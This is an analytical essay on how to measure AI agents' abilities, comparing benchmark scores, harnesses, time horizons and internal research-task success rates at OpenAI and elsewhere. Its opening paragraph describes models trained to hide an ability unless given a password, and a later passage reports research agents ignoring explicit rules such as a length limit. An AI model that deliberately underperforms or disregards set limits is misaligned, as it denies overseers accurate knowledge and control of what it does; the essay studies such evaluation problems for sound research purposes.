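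Testers can check whether their methods reveal a model's ability well enough by trying them on a model whose ability they already know. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to perform badly unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password. Further training on a few good examples often recovered it. This supports using such training when missing an ability would be dangerous. However, a model that lacks an ability because it manages its memory poorly may need different help from one that hides it.

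### Choosing the experiment

A buyer who wants the best agent for a job should compare complete products. Google's Android Bench 2.0 does this for 30 long programming tasks by running each model in its maker's own harness. Pplware's *Próprio teste da Google arrasou o novo Gemini 4 Argon no Android* reports that Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 40% for $1,574.90, GPT-6.1 Sol passed 29.3% for $99.50, and Google's own Gemini 4 Argon passed 21.3% for $267.70. A buyer can use these figures directly, but a researcher can't tell from them whether Gemini did badly because of the model or because of Google's harness.

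To compare the models themselves, testers should run every model in every harness, with repeated runs on the same tasks. If one model wins in every harness, the choice of harness doesn't affect which model comes first. To find out why a harness helps, they should keep the model fixed and change one feature at a time. OpenAI's published scores for Sol, for example, don't show how much of the gain came from keeping the reasoning and how much from condensing the history. That would take two more runs, each with only one of the features switched on.

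Testing every model in every harness can be expensive. Testing five models in four harnesses three times each takes 60 runs of a benchmark. At $20,000 a run, roughly what Astra cost on ARC-AGI-3, the total would be $1.2 million. Attempts at a task cost less than $2 each on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, so the same design is affordable on cheaper tasks. For an expensive benchmark, testers could run all the combinations on a few games, then use the full set of games only for the models whose ranking depends on the harness.

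## Whether test results predict what an agent achieves in real work

Running every model in every harness can show which agent is best at the tasks in a test, but researchers disagree about how well test scores predict how an agent will do an employer's own work. METR's time horizons rate agents by how long the tasks they can complete would take a human. Cotra considers them the most useful way to make benchmark results intuitive. In January 2026 she forecast agents' progress in software engineering for the year, and a month later she concluded from new time horizon results that her forecast had been much too conservative.

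Lee is more doubtful, because benchmark tasks are well defined, self-contained and easy to check. In a workplace, one task often depends on another, the goal may change halfway through, and people may disagree about whether someone did the job well.

Both could be right. A test could rank agents correctly and show roughly how fast they are improving, yet greatly overstate how often they would succeed at work. Similarly, a thermometer that always reads five degrees too high still shows which day was warmer.

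### How tests come to favour tidy tasks

A benchmark may need thousands of runs, so testers usually choose tasks that a program can mark. Witkin quotes METR's own warning that automatic marking restricts the form of solutions, so the tasks are less open-ended and require fewer value judgments.

Developers have a similar reason to prefer such tasks in training. Reinforcement learning rewards a model's successful attempts, so it works best when a computer can check whether an attempt succeeded. As Newsroom America explains, reinforcement learning has driven progress in coding and mathematics but is harder to apply to tasks like choosing a new research direction. Tests therefore tend to measure agents on the work that developers can most easily train them to do, and scores may rise faster than ability at other work.

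Even in programming, a solution that passes the tests may not be good enough to use. According to *AI time horizons double every seven months METR study shows* (2026), human maintainers rejected half of the code changes that had passed SWE-bench's tests, because the code was poor or broke conventions. At that rate, an agent that scores 70% would produce an acceptable change only 35% of the time. But maintainers also send back code written by people, and an agent might fix many of the rejected changes after a round of comments. So the rejections show that the score overstates how often an agent's code is ready to use, but they don't measure how far the agent is behind a human programmer.

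OpenAI's GDPval uses expert judges instead of automatic marking. Experienced professionals based its tasks on their own jobs, but each task is still a fixed assignment written in advance.

### Agents at work inside OpenAI

Companies can also measure how agents do on the tasks that employees give them. OpenAI did this for its research staff in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) and in a November sequel of the same name. In the September report, an AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain and grouped the tasks by how long a person would probably have needed.

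The November report estimates that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks on their own in October, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%. Success also varied greatly with the kind of work. The figures for technical questions and for building environments come from the Russian site iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

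| Kind of work | Agents' success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for running and serving models | 25% |

This variation makes the overall trend harder to interpret. If researchers gave agents only monitoring and serving-code tasks, and monitoring grew from a quarter of the tasks to three quarters, the overall success rate would rise from about 39% to 66% even if the agents had not improved at either. OpenAI acknowledges that changes in what researchers delegate may explain part of the increase. The trend could also understate improvement, since OpenAI's September report found that researchers were handing over more high-level and longer tasks.

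The amount of human help also affects what these figures mean. In the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. The November figures cover tasks that agents completed alone, so the two reports do not form a single series.

The classifier may also miss some failures. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct. OpenAI sells these agents and has an interest in showing progress, although a report that they fail at most multi-hour tasks is unflattering. The figures are good evidence that success on real research tasks is well below 100% and rising quickly, but weaker evidence for the exact rates.

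### Do benchmark horizons overstate real ones?

Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, argues that forecasters have relied far too much on benchmark horizons. From company data, he estimates that agents' 80% horizon, the task length at which they succeed 80% of the time, is about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Forecasts based on benchmarks put these horizons at about 6 and 9 hours, which is 41 and 33 times as long. He adds that OpenAI's real 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than those forecasts implied.

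The benchmark side of this comparison is projected rather than measured, using a rule of thumb that the 80% time horizon doubles with every five points on Epoch AI's capability index. If the rule places a new model's score ten points too far along METR's trend, the projected horizon is four times as long as it should be.

Part of the gap may also come from differences in the expertise of the people used for comparison. METR times skilled people who are new to a codebase, and Naam accepts that an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. If the companies' estimates assume an expert who is ten times faster, the remaining gaps are about 4-fold for Google and 3-fold for OpenAI. Naam is right that this adjustment doesn't close the gap, but it could account for most of it.

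Real requests can also be ambiguous or impossible, which lowers an 80% horizon by a much larger proportion than a 50% horizon. The agent from the earlier section has a 50% horizon of 4 hours and an 80% horizon of 48 minutes. If 10% of its tasks were impossible, its 50% horizon would fall to about 3 hours and its 80% horizon to 22 minutes. If more than 20% were impossible, it would have no 80% horizon. Naam raised his OpenAI figure to allow for bad requests and faulty tools, but it is uncertain how large that correction should be.

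Working conditions also differ. METR gives an agent complete instructions and checks that it has enough tokens. An employee may type one vague sentence, expecting to add details later, or stop a run after having a better idea. On the other hand, employees probably don't delegate tasks they expect an agent to fail. That would make the companies' success rates higher than they would be on a random sample of research work, and the real gap larger than Naam's.

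The claim about slow growth depends on the choice of 80%. METR's formula for time horizons gives a rough estimate of OpenAI's internal horizons from its four success rates, if the length of tasks in each group is typically near the middle of the group's range (about 2.8 hours for the shorter tasks and 5.7 hours for the longer ones).

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 2.6 times |
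| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than the four months Newsroom America gives for METR's chart, while the 80% horizon hardly grew. The agents improved more on longer tasks than on shorter ones, which flattens the fitted curve and limits growth in the 80% horizon. The estimates in the second row are especially uncertain because they extend the curve to tasks much shorter than any in the two groups. The 16-minute estimate for October matches Naam's figure partly by luck, because he also adjusted for bad requests.

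Naam therefore has a good case against treating a benchmark horizon as the length of job to give an agent without supervision. His case that real ability is growing much more slowly than test results is less convincing. It holds for the 80% horizon, but that is the figure a few impossible requests distort most.

### Research without an answer key

OpenAI's classifier can judge only tasks with a recognisable outcome. In METR's update of November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues also tested agents on work that depends more on judgment. In one task, a model had to design a new test of AI, and METR's researchers scored the design. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff considered none of these designs useful. Yet METR describes newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

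Those two descriptions are hard to reconcile, unless a design can meet a minimum standard and still be one a researcher wouldn't want to use. Either way, the models improved on a task that no program can grade. The labels don't show how fast they improved, because nobody knows whether the step from "borderline" to "clearly above" is as large as the step before it.

In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Newsroom America reports this comparison without numbers, so the gap could be small or large. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish.

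In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on whole research projects. They took two unpublished AI papers and asked each paper's authors to write down its main research questions. Agents then had six days, and thousands of dollars for computing and model use, to answer the questions and write their own papers. Since the original results were not online, the agents could not have looked them up or learned them in training.

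The original authors rejected both of the agents' papers. To find out why, the researchers spent over a hundred hours reading the agents' logs. The agents had proposed some directions that the reviewers found impressive, but dropped them after quick tests on poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious goals within the first day and never fundamentally changed their approach. Their own automated reviews found many of the problems the experts later raised, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats to the papers. They also ignored explicit rules, including a length limit, and stopped after spending less than half of their model budget.

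This evidence is useful because a score alone would not reveal any of these habits. The researchers acknowledge that the study covers only two papers, that the reviewers knew they were reading AI-written work, and that the reviewers may have preferred their own approach. Several of the researchers are also known for doubting that AI will soon automate research, although they recruited colleagues who disagree.

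The study also lacked a human comparison. The original authors had worked on their questions for months, while the agents had six days. A capable team that was new to the topic might also have written a paper that deserved rejection in that time. The result therefore shows that the agents fell short of a publishable standard, but not that they did worse than people would have in the same time.

Some of the failures may come from the harness, the software around the model. A reader commenting on the study pointed out that tracking a budget, deciding when to stop exploring and calling for reviews all depend partly on the harness. A harness that reminded the agent of its remaining budget every few hours might fix the underspending, but it seems less likely to fix the tendency to abandon good ideas on bad evidence.

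### Reliability

An agent can become more capable without becoming more reliable. In late 2025, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of about 4 hours and 49 minutes, the longest it had measured until then. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* notes that the model's 80% horizon was 27 minutes, about the same as for older models. The new model was therefore much more useful to someone willing to try a task several times, but hardly more useful to someone who needed four successes out of five.

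Reliability matters most when a job has many steps that must all succeed. If an agent succeeds at 90% of steps and its failures are independent, it completes ten steps in a row about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). To complete all ten 90% of the time, it would have to succeed at about 99% of steps.

Failures at different steps of a job often aren't independent. An agent that succeeds at 90% of steps could complete as many as 90% of ten-step jobs if it tends to get all the steps in a job right or all of them wrong, as it may when it either understands a codebase or doesn't. Agents can also correct mistakes. If the same agent noticed and repaired half of its failures, it would succeed at 95% of steps and, if the remaining failures were independent, finish ten in a row 60% of the time. The success rate for a single step therefore doesn't reliably predict the success rate for a job, and testers should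 measure whole jobs.

A single weak step can also greatly reduce an agent's chance of finishing a job. Suppose nine steps each work 99% of the time and the tenth works 25% of the time, the rate at which OpenAI's agents succeeded at writing serving code. The agent finishes the job 23% of the time. If a person who never fails takes over the weak step, the success rate rises to 91%. In *On Jaggedness*, Coey therefore expects companies to reorganise work into sequences of tasks in which AI does well at every step. If they do, a test that copies today's jobs might underestimate how much an agent can contribute to the reorganised work.

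Testers can measure several aspects of reliability separately. Repeated runs of one task show whether an agent is consistent, and in most sets of runs in METR's data, the agent either always succeeds or always fails. OpenAI's intervention rate measures how often an agent needs help during a task.

The time an agent saves also depends on how easily a person can spot its failures. Suppose an agent succeeds 46% of the time at a task that takes a researcher 3 hours, and the researcher does the task alone whenever the agent has failed. If checking the result takes half an hour, the average time is 2 hours and 7 minutes (0.5 + 0.54 × 3), a saving of almost 30%. If checking takes an hour and a half, the average is 3 hours and 7 minutes, which is longer than doing the task without the agent. A benchmark would give the agent the same score in both cases.

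### From completed tasks to faster projects

Even a reliable agent may not speed up a project much if it can do only part of the work. If agents make half of a project a hundred times faster and leave the other half unchanged, the whole project goes slightly less than twice as fast. Kirgis and colleagues expect such bottlenecks to limit how much agents can accelerate AI research, unless agents also get better at the open-ended parts.

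OpenAI's figures fit this pattern so far. iXBT reports that the working time of OpenAI's agents grew 11-fold, from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day. On OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch index, its best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, only about 17% faster than the 14 points a year that Epoch AI estimates for the frontier since late 2024. But most of the increase in agent use came after May 2026, so its effects may not yet show in the models. The two versions of the index also may not be strictly comparable.

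At Anthropic, METR measured a much larger acceleration and attributed most of it to AI. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whom Naam cites, find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. They all accept that the models' scores rose faster, but they disagree about how much the agents contributed to the rise, which no test of the agents alone can determine. An agent's results inside a company depend on its skill and on the code, data and chips it can use there.

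Researchers at OpenAI value the agents despite their failures. In one survey, the median researcher would have given up 40% of the team's staff to keep the best coding agents for three months. In a separate question, the median researcher would have given up 30% of the team's computing. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) describes another survey, in which 27 of 28 researchers preferred the latest internal model to a mid-career engineer with a 2024 model. These were hypothetical choices by employees of the company that makes the agents, so the percentages shouldn't be taken literally. But the choices make sense if researchers pick suitable tasks and step in when an agent gets stuck, because an agent that usually fails alone can still be very useful with that help.

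### A study that could settle the question

To find out how well a test predicts real work, researchers would have to run the same agents, with the same budgets and graders, on both the test and a set of real tasks. They should draw the real tasks at random from everything a workplace needs done, before anyone decides which tasks to delegate. Experts should grade the results without knowing whether a person or an agent produced them. Some people should also attempt tasks from both sets, so that task lengths can be compared.

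With invented results for two agents, such a study might look like this.

| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test tasks, marked by a program | 60% | 80% | 20 points |
| Test tasks, marked by experts | 45% | 55% | 10 points |
| Real tasks, marked by experts | 30% | 40% | 10 points |

Agent 2 scores 40 points lower on real work than on the test. The middle row shows that 25 of those points come from stricter marking and 15 from harder or messier tasks. The test ranks the two agents correctly but makes the difference between them look twice as large as it is, entirely because of the marking. A developer could improve the benchmark by changing how it marks solutions, without replacing the tasks.

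Researchers would need more than two agents and a large sample of tasks to establish a general rule. With 200 real tasks, each success rate has a 95% margin of error of about 7 percentage points. Researchers would also have to repeat the study with new models and newly sampled tasks to learn whether gains on the test still predict gains at work. To measure the effect on whole projects, they could give the agents to randomly chosen teams and compare how much work teams finish with and without them.

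The main obstacle is probably access to real tasks, which contain confidential code and plans. The companies with the most data on agents at work also sell the agents. METR studied Anthropic from the inside, but the company redacted material it thought could help other AI developers. For outsiders to trust such a study, a company would have to let independent graders choose the sample and publish the success rates, even if the tasks stayed secret.
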